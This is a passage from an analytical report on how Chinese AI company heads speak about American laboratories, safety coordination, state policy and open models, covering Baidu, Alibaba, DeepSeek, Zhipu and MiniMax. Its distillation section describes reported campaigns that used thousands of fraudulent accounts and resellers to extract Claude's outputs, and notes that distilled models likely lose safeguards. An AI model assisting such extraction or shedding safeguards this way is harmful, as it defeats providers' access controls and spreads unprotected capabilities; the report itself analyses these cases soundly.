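Yan's interview, in which he was speaking to British investors, gives some idea of how a message to foreigners changes when Chinese editors present it to readers at home. Zimubang's article opened with his warning about the last 5%. Tang Puji's article in Guancha left the warning out, and its headline said that Chinese engineering efficiency was catching up with America's brute-force spending on computing. It kept his contrast between closed and collaborative ecosystems but omitted his remark that AGI should belong to no single country. Yan would have seemed more competitive to Guancha's readers than to Zimubang's.

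Differences between a company head's foreign and domestic image can therefore come from the press as well as from the speaker. Only a speech or interview on the same questions for a Chinese audience could show whether Yan himself changes his message. Liang is no easier to compare, because his two interviews with Anyong were both for Chinese readers. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* reports that DeepSeek did not respond to an interview request in January 2025.

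### Robin Li and the other heads

Robin Li of Baidu spoke with the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February 2025. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) quotes him as saying that "innovation can't be planned" and that companies must keep investing to stay at the forefront. The quoted remarks are not about American laboratories.

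Baidu did have business with an American company at the time. Media reports in 2024 suggested that Apple had approached it about providing AI services for iPhones in China. The day after Li's appearance, Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 3% on a report that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on its phones and was considering Alibaba instead. Alibaba's shares rose almost 8.5%. Apple had reportedly passed over DeepSeek because it thought the start-up lacked the staff and experience to support such a large customer. Investors value this commercial access, but a contract to supply a phone maker would not require Baidu or Alibaba to discuss dangerous capabilities with OpenAI.

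This comparison does not include Joe Tsai, Kai-Fu Lee or Zhang Peng, whose views on American laboratories still need to be examined. They may have spoken on the subject.

| Speaker | Date and venue | Commercial access | Scientific exchange | Safety coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | July 2024, interview; 20 May 2026, investor meeting (unconfirmed) | Wants chips at a reasonable price | Wants Chinese companies to contribute inventions; favours open models | None proposed in the published accounts of the meeting |
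| Yan Junjie | Autumn 2026, British podcast | Designs models to run on any chip | Plans open weights until AGI | None proposed in the two Chinese reports |
| Robin Li | 11 February 2025, Dubai | Urges continued investment; no reported remark on American suppliers | No reported remark | No reported remark |
| Joe Tsai, Kai-Fu Lee, Zhang Peng | – | Open | Open | Open |

### Safety coordination with a named laboratory

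In the statements described above, Liang, Yan and Li neither propose nor accept safety coordination with a named Western laboratory. The statements come from a handful of occasions, none devoted to safety, so one of the three men may have proposed it elsewhere. Whether Tsai, Lee or Zhang has proposed or accepted such coordination is an open question.

Some company heads have made the same promises as their Western counterparts. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments, which several American companies had signed, and Zhang has signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But under the Seoul commitments, each company is to set its own limits, and the scientists at the dialogues do not represent OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Safety coordination would go further if, for example, Zhang offered to run the same biological weapons test as Anthropic and exchange the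 results.

A case that Forbes reported in the summer of 2026 suggests why exchanging incident reports could be useful. According to NDTV Profit's summary, a Chinese-speaking hacker attacked as many as 100 organisations using AI agents, including DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and an older version of Claude. Anthropic could look for the part of such an attack that ran on Claude, and DeepSeek could look for any part that passed through its own servers, but neither could see the whole attack without information from the other.

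### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model thousands or millions of requests and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) calls this a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The company objects to competitors doing it without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

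By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They used services that resell access to Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Of the three companies, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. In some of these, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would provide examples for teaching another model to reason. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria or rewrite politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship.

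Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the accusation more credible than a total alone would. However, Anthropic's post describes the evidence without including the records, so outsiders cannot check how the company separated the laboratories' requests from those of other customers.

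Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June 2026 of using thousands of fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the counts from a report Anthropic published in September.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
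|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure in EconoTimes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |

The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. But DeepSeek's figure for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire count in February. If both figures are right, the February accusation did not deter the company.

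On 8 September the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The list includes four of the six companies whose heads are compared here, all but Baidu and 01.AI. The agencies considered distillation a core part of several companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* adds that the agencies named DeepSeek's R1 among the models trained this way, using data from versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok.

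### What the companies answered

CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment on the February accusation. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that DeepSeek had not publicly answered a similar charge that OpenAI made to a US congressional committee earlier that month. None of the three companies had replied in public or to the press when TechInformed published its account. Four web searches in English and one in Chinese also found no reply, but these are too few to rule one out, and they hardly covered Alibaba and Zhipu, which Anthropic accused later. In September, Shepard reported that the accused companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

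The Chinese government responded in their place. An embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, called the American claims a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". The foreign ministry called them smears and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, and the commerce ministry called them "groundless and legally unsound". As reported, none of these replies deals with the accounts or requests that Anthropic describes.

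The companies' silence is only weak evidence that the accusations are true. A lawyer would probably advise any company in this position to say nothing, and once ministries have spoken, a founder who comments risks contradicting them. Neither Chinese article about Yan's podcast mentions the dispute, though Anthropic had attributed about four-fifths of the February exchanges to his company.

Others have defended distillation. Tech.co's *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* reports the arguments that copying can help a model catch up but never overtake, and that it keeps any one laboratory from getting too far ahead. Fortune (2026) placed the February accusation in a debate over where "industry standard practice begins". American companies' conduct is part of that debate. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used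 OpenAI's outputs to train its models. These points weaken the idea that distillation is a uniquely Chinese offence, but they do not excuse fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic's description of them is accurate.

### How the dispute affects trust

For the American laboratories, the main issue is whether a Chinese company would keep a promise that nobody can easily check. If MiniMax broke Anthropic's terms millions of times, as alleged, Anthropic has little reason to trust what it says about a dangerous capability. Anthropic also argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against, for example, help with biological weapons, and that publishing the distilled model's weights would spread the danger. The loss of safeguards is plausible, because a developer who wants Claude's programming skill has no need to copy its refusals, but the post reports no test of a distilled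 model.

From the Chinese side, Anthropic looks like a competitor that uses safety to protect its lead. It refuses to sell Claude in China, supports limits on chip exports and used the February post to argue for them. It wrote that these Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, so they do not prove that the controls have failed. According to NDTV Profit, an engineer who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models, though not the company's head, rejected the September 2026 calls to slow AI development because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

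Liang and Anthropic both believe that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese laboratories back. The day after Anthropic's post, *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* reported that Zhipu was asking for help with such a shortage. Liang credits his team's efficiency for how well DeepSeek has done with so little computing power. But if Anthropic is right, part of that efficiency came from the American computing power used to produce Claude's answers, which DeepSeek obtained. The exchange counts cannot settle this, because they do not show how much a model improved by training on those answers.

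The defences against distillation also get in the way of joint safety testing. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive requests aimed at one narrow ability. A safety evaluation can look much the same, because testers may send a model thousands of similar questions about computer viruses or pathogens. ExecutiveGov reports that the American agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model could then not be sure it was seeing the model's real behaviour.

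The agencies also want American companies to share intelligence about distillation with one another, and Anthropic already passes technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Safety coordination would also require channels for reporting incidents to competitors, but the companies are building these ones for use against Chinese laboratories.

Distillation could also weaken agreed limits on computing power. If OpenAI and DeepSeek both promised not to train any model with more than a certain amount, either company could still gain some of the abilities of the other's best model by distilling it, while staying under the limit. Shared tests that each company runs on its own models would avoid most of these problems, because neither would need access to the other's systems. Each would still have to trust the results the other reported, unless both accepted the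 same outside examiner.

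## How closely their statements follow state policy

Company heads come closest to Chinese state policy when they support open source and promise that AI will help the economy. But they use few of the government's own phrases, and at least one of them spoke out on openness and loss of control before President Xi Jinping did. Zhang Peng of Zhipu has gone further than official policy by endorsing a ban on superintelligence.

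### How the state can influence what they say

The most direct evidence of state influence is Beijing's reported order to DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report for the order and lists no such instruction to Zhipu or Alibaba. Such a rule lets officials block an interview, but it doesn't determine Liang Wenfeng's views. If the rule still applied in November 2025, someone had presumably approved DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli's appearance at a state-backed conference that month, yet he gave his bleak forecast about jobs there.

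Leaders can also make their wishes known in person. On 17 February 2025 Xi met the heads of private companies in Beijing, and his guests included Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Such an invitation suggests to officials, banks and customers that a company is in favour, which gives its head a reason not to embarrass his hosts. But the meeting cannot explain Liang's support for open models, because he had promised seven months earlier to keep DeepSeek's models open.

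State money creates a similar obligation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and argues that its valuation partly reflects expected state support. It also found that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. Local governments offer office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, and companies often value the access most. A founder who publicly criticised policy could lose that access without anyone issuing an order.

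Regulators' power over the companies is more formal. A company needs to pass a security assessment before it launches a public chatbot, and since October 2026 it has had to register some transfers of AI technology abroad.

Company heads learn at official conferences which phrases are in use. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on Chinese technology policy, Samm Sacks describes officials and academics choosing their words carefully on stage in Shanghai, and companies interpreting those words as guidance. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quote Xu Li, the head of SenseTime, repeating two of Xi's phrases on the day of the speech and adding that they had "deeply inspired" him. SenseTime is not one of the six companies, but Xu's answer is an example of close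 imitation. The recorded statements of Liang, Zhang Peng and Yan Junjie are very different from his.

### The official line from 2024 to 2026

China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use, and warned that future AI might compete with people for control. In July 2025 the government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference, which supported open-source communities and gave the United Nations the main role in setting rules. That September, the second version of the framework added a category for secondary risks, the wider effects that AI's use has on society.

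Xi mentioned loss of control in January 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, but he was talking about future technologies in general. According to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, his first known mention of it in connection with AI came on 17 July, in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

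Xi made four points in that speech (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He first urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays under human control. The other two points were about respect for different civilisations and global governance. Under the heading of safety, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security", a complaint about American restrictions that AP calls longstanding.

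Arcesati thinks Xi's reference to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) could indicate a growing worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably. But both terms were already in the 2025 framework, so Xi may just have used his officials' vocabulary. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group finds it more telling that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his speech, when leaders used to mention it at the end, if at all.

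Observers at the conference disagreed about how much had changed. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin, writing in the same publication, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He also found that laboratories treated safety as compliance and gave little priority to loss of control. Both accounts may be accurate, because a president can raise a subject long before regulators ask companies to act on it. In that case, a company head who only followed the rules would have had no reason to discuss loss of control, even after the speech.

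The third version of the framework came out on 14 September 2026. At the foreign ministry's daily briefing the next day, spokesman Guo Jiakun described it as an updated classification of risks with recommendations for technical and administrative safeguards. He was answering a question about American calls to slow AI development. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as wanting stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". That concern had already appeared in technical guidance and then in the president's statements.

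### Who used a phrase first

| Theme | Official statement | Company head | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | July 2025: the action plan supports open-source communities. 17 July 2026: Xi urges countries to "encourage open source" | July 2024: Liang promises that DeepSeek will not close its models. January 2026: Tang Jie calls AGI technology open and transparent | Both men before Xi's speech; state support for open source is older |
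| Loss of control | September 2024: the first framework warns of it. 17 July 2026: Xi names it in a speech on AI | October 2025: Zhang Peng signs a call to ban superintelligence until it is safe and controllable | The framework, then Zhang, then Xi |
| Spread of AI through the economy | August 2025: a government plan aims for more than 90% adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2030 | November 2025: Eddie Wu is fully confident that China will reach the target | The government |
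| No single owner | 17 July 2026: Xi says AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" | Autumn 2026: Yan Junjie says AGI should not belong to any one company, country or organisation | Xi |
| Service to the nation | 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" | January 2026: Tang names helping the country as a long-term goal of Zhipu. July 2026: he says AI should serve national strategy | The government, though in different words |
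| "Overstretching" national security | January 2025: the Commerce Ministry makes the complaint. 17 July 2026: Xi repeats it | None in the statements compared here | The government |
| "Inherent and secondary risks" | 17 July 2026: Xi. 15 September 2026: the foreign ministry | None in the statements compared here | The government |

Wu's remark is the clearest case of a company head following the state. At a government-organised conference, he endorsed a target that officials had set a few months earlier, citing both its number and its year. Alibaba sells cloud computing and AI services, though, so he would have welcomed the target anyway.

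On open source, the state and the companies seem to have influenced each other. The state promised to support open-source communities in its 2021 five-year plan, well before Liang founded DeepSeek. But Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, argues that officials and their advisers made openness more central to AI policy after the success of DeepSeek-V3 in late 2024. She cites a growing legal debate on how to govern open models, and articles in the party's theory journal that credit open-source AI for much of China's strength. If she is right, Liang's choice to release open models helped shape the policy he now appears to follow.

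Zhang Peng's signature fits the official line least well. The letter he signed shares officials' aim of keeping AI under human control, but it calls for developers to stop until they can do so. The official texts from 2024 to 2026 described above contain no such ban. He also signed nine months before Xi's speech, and an American nonprofit organised the letter, so he is unlikely to have signed it to please Beijing. Officials do not appear to have objected, but signing required nothing of Zhipu at the time, so his signature shows only that a company head could take this position without obvious punishment.

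Yan's remark resembles an earlier one by Xi. But Yan included companies in his list of unsuitable owners, which Xi did not, and the idea that AGI should belong to everyone is common among AI founders in many countries. Yan was also speaking to British investors, and the Guancha article about his interview left the remark out, which suggests he wasn't trying to impress Chinese officials.

Tang sounds most like an official. In a January 2026 letter, which Chen published, he wrote that helping users, the country and the world's technological progress had become Zhipu's long-term goals. That July he added a technical plan. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a South Korean commentary on his memo, says he wants Zhipu to build human ethics, social norms and national law into its models' values instead of adding safety filters afterwards. It argues that users could remove a filter but not values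 built in this way, so a free Chinese model would still follow Chinese law on foreign servers. But Tang has only announced an aim, and nobody has shown that a model's values can survive determined retraining.

Company heads don't repeat the government's diplomatic complaints. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports that the Commerce Ministry objected to the "generalization of the concept of national security" eighteen months before Xi's speech, probably a different translation of the Chinese phrase Xi used. Liang has good reason to agree, since American export controls limit the chips he can buy, but he told his investors about a shortage of resources and his hope of buying chips at a reasonable price. Graylin's Chinese contacts named export controls and American blacklists as their main grievance, and he reports that Alibaba is lobbying against its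 own blacklisting. The companies therefore share the government's complaint, but their heads describe it as a business problem, which is sensible because companies with customers abroad have little use for a diplomatic slogan.

They also say little about the United Nations or about helping developing countries, although Tang's example of Malaysia's national AI platform comes close to the latter. They do not discuss political censorship, the subject Graylin found regulators focused on most. The table does not cover Robin Li, Joe Tsai or Kai-Fu Lee, so these omissions may not apply to them.

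### The talks on limiting foreign access

The hardest case to explain began in the summer of 2026, when part of the government was considering limits on exactly what Tang and Liang support. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* carries a Reuters report of 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had held meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended.

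Two of Reuters' three unnamed sources said the participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open. One source said officials had also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may invest in AI start-ups. The limits might apply only to future models, and nobody had decided on their scope. Part of the motive was Chinese officials' fear that Washington might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, against them.

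On 10 July Yan wrote to MiniMax's staff about the company's falling share price. He promised to take no salary until the company achieved AGI and to give shares worth 1% of the company to support the open-source community, as National Business Daily reported. Tang's memo defending open frontier AI became public on 11 July, six days before Xi praised open source.

Tang had already described AGI as open and transparent in January, before the reported talks began, so the dates do not support seeing him as a dissident whom the president later vindicated. Zhipu took part in those talks, so Tang probably knew when he wrote the memo that officials were still undecided, which left him more room to speak. In the memo, which soon reached the press, he may have been lobbying, repeating what he already believed, or both.

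When Graylin asked laboratory leaders about this at the Shanghai conference, they told him that the government had not pressured them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. He saw three ways to reconcile this with the press reports: officials had not told the laboratories, the government was divided, or it was considering something narrower than a general ban on open weights.

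Reuters had reported that Alibaba and Zhipu were present, so at least some of the laboratories were probably informed. Reuters did not list DeepSeek or MiniMax, whose leaders may have known less at that stage.

The evidence for a divided government is weaker than it first appears. In the same summer, the planning agency both attended the talks on limits and issued a plan at the Shanghai conference for sharing AI with other countries, including a promise of "global public scientific goods" for developing ones. Xi's speech did not rule out restrictions either. Loke reads his "openness" as a broad commitment to share know-how and infrastructure, which would not oblige China to publish the weights of every model. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the speech as a sign that Beijing is not ready to give up open source, but she also expects stricter rules on what Chinese companies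 may release.

### The draft rules of October 2026

The government's published proposal supports the third of Graylin's explanations. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of six, including some tools for writing malicious code and large models trained on what the state classes as "core data". The other 17 would need an export licence.

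ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains which large models would need one. A developer would require a licence to export a model's weights, source code or training methods if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

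No Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent Chinese models exceeded two trillion parameters, including Baidu's Ernie 5.0, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Zhipu had no models that large, though their next ones might be. The third condition is the vaguest, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count, and a single favourable ranking on a narrow measure might be enough.

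These thresholds have generous exceptions. The rules do not cover technology that a company has already published. New open-source releases would receive licences automatically, which the ministry calls approval on filing (即报即出) in answers that IT Home printed. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the proposal would leave most foreign access alone, because foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps and APIs. It would mainly affect companies that sell or license their technology privately, or install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines.

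The published draft therefore does not apply the limits that Reuters described in July to ordinary open releases by Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The companies may have influenced this, as the ministry says it consulted the main ones beforehand. etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays an account from a social-media outlet of the state broadcaster, in which two Beijing lawyers compare the draft with one from a few months earlier and find that it now reflects several of the companies' concerns. According to the same account, drafting began in the first half of 2026, which was before Tang wrote his memo. A state outlet has reason to present the process as cooperative, but the number of exceptions in the draft is consistent with its account.

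Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 20 November, five days after the public comment period closed, so no limit had taken final effect by then. Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, including in deals they had already begun. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad, according to the state broadcaster's outlet. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to rely on the promised exceptions until the final rules appear.

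Registration gives officials new information and could become a means of control. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration. The form covers exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases. The ministry could also tighten the automatic licensing procedure later. Founders who have to file papers for each major release have another reason to stay on good terms with officials.

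A company head can repeat some official phrases about AI without committing himself to either open source or export controls, because officials have used almost the same words to support both. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson justifies the draft restrictions by the need to keep AI under human control and calls AI "an important driver of shared prosperity and common security". Xi had used almost the same words in July to introduce his call for openness. The spokesperson also cited threats to national security, although Xi had objected three months earlier to stretching that concept too far.

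### Pressure, shared interest and shared belief

A company head may agree with the state because of pressure, shared interest or shared belief. Wu may praise the adoption target because officials expect him to, because it will bring customers to Alibaba, or because he thinks AI will improve people's lives. His statement doesn't show which of these is the reason.

If state pressure were the main cause, the people most exposed to it should follow the state's language most closely. Tang, who founded Zhipu with state backing, fits this prediction, but Liang does not, even though the state owns part of DeepSeek and has reportedly restricted its contact with the media. In published accounts of his meeting with investors, he defends openness with arguments about price, profit and DeepSeek's vision, although a state fund was about to invest.

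A change in policy would better test whether the company heads' statements follow the state's position, but the two sides have not yet clearly disagreed on open source. They came close during the talks in the summer of 2026, which then produced draft rules that exempt most of what Tang, Liang and Yan want to do. Yan's plan to publish weights until AGI arrives, reported in November, therefore did not put him in conflict with Beijing. The plan would be stronger evidence of independence if the final rules required a real review of each open release and he repeated it after the ministry had rejected one.

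## How business interests shape their statements

Business interest explains Robin Li's changes of position on open models better than any other motive. He argued for closed models while Baidu led the Chinese market and praised openness after DeepSeek overtook it. Baidu then withheld the weights of its next flagship model. Commercial motives also account for much of what Alibaba publishes. They explain less about DeepSeek and Zhipu, which kept publishing their best models after they became leaders in China.

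### Harry Shum's rule

At the March 2024 panel in Beijing, ByteDance's Li Hang repeated a rule he had heard from computer scientist Harry Shum the year before. In Bit Wise's translation, the best company will definitely keep its model closed, and so will the second-best if it wants to compete for first place. Companies in third and fourth place might publish theirs to gain an advantage. Li Hang thought history supported this, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models closed while Meta and Amazon opened theirs. He said Meta and others publish their models because it benefits them.

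The rule makes commercial sense. A leading company has paying customers and would lose some if anyone could run its model for free. A company far behind has less revenue to lose, and a free model may attract developers who would otherwise ignore the company.

If the same interests shape what company heads say, the heads of leading companies should argue for closed models and the heads of trailing companies for open ones. They should also change their arguments when their companies' market positions change. This second prediction is the most useful test, because people's convictions seldom change with market rankings.

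Under the rule, trailing companies only "might" publish, so a trailing company that stays closed doesn't strictly break it. The rule also doesn't specify whether to rank a company within China or worldwide, which matters for Baidu because in early 2024 it was ahead of its Chinese competitors but behind OpenAI. The Chinese ranking seems fairer for Baidu, because the South China Morning Post describes its home market as largely shielded from foreign models by protectionism and censorship.

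### Baidu's two reversals

Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, ahead of China's other big technology companies. A year later the South China Morning Post still called it the leading contender in China's effort to build a rival to ChatGPT.

On 11 April 2024, Baidu CEO Robin Li told his staff that open models mattered little, according to *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024). Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* gives a fuller account of the leaked speech. Li said people at Baidu had argued intensely about whether to make Ernie open when it came out. They decided against it because other companies were sure to publish open models, so one more would make little difference. Baidu would also have had to maintain a separate open version, which he did not think worthwhile.

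His main argument was that a closed model earns revenue, and that only a company with revenue can attract computing power and talent. He also claimed that a closed model is cheaper and faster to run than an open one of equal capability. He added that the best small models are distilled from large ones, which favours whoever owns a large model. The later accusations of unauthorised distillation suggest that competitors can gain part of that advantage even when the weights stay secret.

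Li also denied that publishing a model brings in useful help from outside. Programmers can improve Linux because they can read its code, but with a model, he said, it is hard to understand "why the parameters are the way they are" (TechNode, 2024). Meta's own staff still did most of the work on its open model Llama. But outsiders can find faults. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, described one (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). When a Qwen model removed a person from a photograph, the rest of the picture shifted slightly. Lin said his team would never have thought of this problem without users' reports, and a later version largely fixed it.

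Li advised start-ups to build applications instead of models, and told them not to fear that Baidu would copy their products. Baidu sells access to Ernie, so it stood to gain if they took his advice. At a Harvard forum that month, Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company 360, called claims that open models are inferior "nonsense". Caixin Global (2024) reports that many people took this as a reply to Li. Zhou also had a business interest, because his company was putting language models into its products and good free models would make that cheaper.

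Li kept making his case through 2024, though more mildly in public. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 4 July, he said that open and closed models were both useless without applications (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). The same month, Zhang (2025) recalls, he called open models an "intellectual tax", a Chinese expression for something only the gullible pay for. Sun (2024) reports that he said in a closed-door talk in September that open models were too inefficient.

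Li softened his opposition to open source within weeks of DeepSeek releasing R1 in January 2025. On 11 February he told an audience in Dubai that if a company opens its technology, many people will be curious enough to try it, and the technology will spread much faster. The Standard's *Baidu CEO says more AI spend still needed despite DeepSeek* notes that he had previously called closed models the only viable path, and that few members of the public had adopted Ernie. Yicai Global's *‘Innovation Can't Be Planned,’ Baidu's Robin Li Says* quotes him as adding that open source "can help you get more attention".

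That week Baidu announced that it would publish its next models from June and make its premium chatbot free. Fortune (2025) wrote that by March chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot had passed Ernie in popularity, and that developers around the world paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek. Baidu had built DeepSeek's R1 into its own search engine. It later published the Ernie 4.5 family, and now states on its *Qianfan-VL* page on the Hugging Face platform that "true simplicity is rooted in open source".

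Baidu released the weights of earlier models but not those of its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, The Decoder noted. Baidu presented the model in November 2025, and in January 2026 it ranked eighth in the world and first among Chinese models in LMArena's user ranking. Baidu did not release the weights of Ernie 5.1 in May either, according to The Decoder, so nobody outside the company could check its efficiency claims. At its Baidu World event in 2026, Baidu launched two more specialised Ernie models and offered them to business customers through an API, etnet reports.

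| Date | Baidu's position | Li on models | Baidu's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Leading Chinese contender | Open models matter little; closed ones make money | Keeps Ernie closed |
| February 2025 | Ernie little used by the public; DeepSeek draws the attention | Openness spreads technology faster | Announces an open Ernie 4.5 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | First among Chinese models on LMArena | Speed of iteration is "the only competitive moat" | Keeps Ernie 5.0 closed |

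The rule predicts both changes. However, Baidu withheld Ernie 5.0 at its launch, two months before the ranking, so it was acting on its own opinion of the model. Li may also have learned from DeepSeek, as he said he did, that openness wins users, but that is itself a commercial reason.

State policy explains the sequence less well, because officials supported open source throughout, even while Baidu kept Ernie 5.0 and 5.1 closed. The idea of openness as a shared good does not explain it either. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) published a report that listed Ernie among the models representing Chinese open source and described open AI as "cooperation that goes beyond competition" (超越竞争的合作), but Baidu presented its closed flagship less than four months later.

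Li's reported reasons for closing and for opening Baidu's models do not include safety. In the accounts of his 2024 speech, he talks about cost, capability and revenue, although a company that keeps its weights closed could easily claim to be protecting the public from misuse. Baidu's decisions to close or open its models therefore do not indicate whether he worries about catastrophic risk.

### Alibaba's free models and its cloud

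Alibaba can give a model away and still earn money from its users. A company may try a small Qwen model for free, build a product on it, and then need to rent computers to serve customers. Some companies will rent from Alibaba Cloud, but others will go to Amazon or buy their own machines, so Alibaba needs to win enough of them to justify the cost of training.

At AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin said that much of the Qwen team's business is closely related to Alibaba Cloud's customers. Because those customers are so diverse, the team also supplies guardrails and embeddings, which turn text into numbers that software can search and compare.

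Lin's account of Qwen's openness, which began in August 2023, sounds less calculated. The team had built a very small model, with 1.8 billion parameters, for its own experiments. Lin saw no reason to publish an almost unusable model until a junior colleague pointed out that many students lacked the computing power to experiment with a model of 7 billion parameters and could finish their degrees with this one. Phone manufacturers later asked for a model between the two sizes. Korean engineers told Lin they had passed over Qwen because it understood no Korean, and friends in Pakistan pressed him to add Urdu. By its third generation, Qwen covered 119 languages and dialects.

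Generosity and business are hard to separate in this account, because students who use a free Qwen model may later choose software for an employer, and each new language opens another market. Lin's stories explain how particular models came about better than why Alibaba kept funding them. They also come from an engineer, so they do not show how Joe Tsai or Eddie Wu would justify the policy. But Wu has a strong interest in it, because the data centres he wants to build by 2032 will need customers.

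Alibaba offers free models but keeps some of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. This suits a cloud company because the free models attract developers, and the most demanding of them can pay to use the closed ones.

Selling cloud computing cannot be the whole explanation, because Baidu was also selling it in April 2024, when Li defended closed models and named Alibaba among the companies that had published theirs. The two companies may have differed because Baidu had the better-known model and more to lose, while Alibaba needed developers to notice Qwen.

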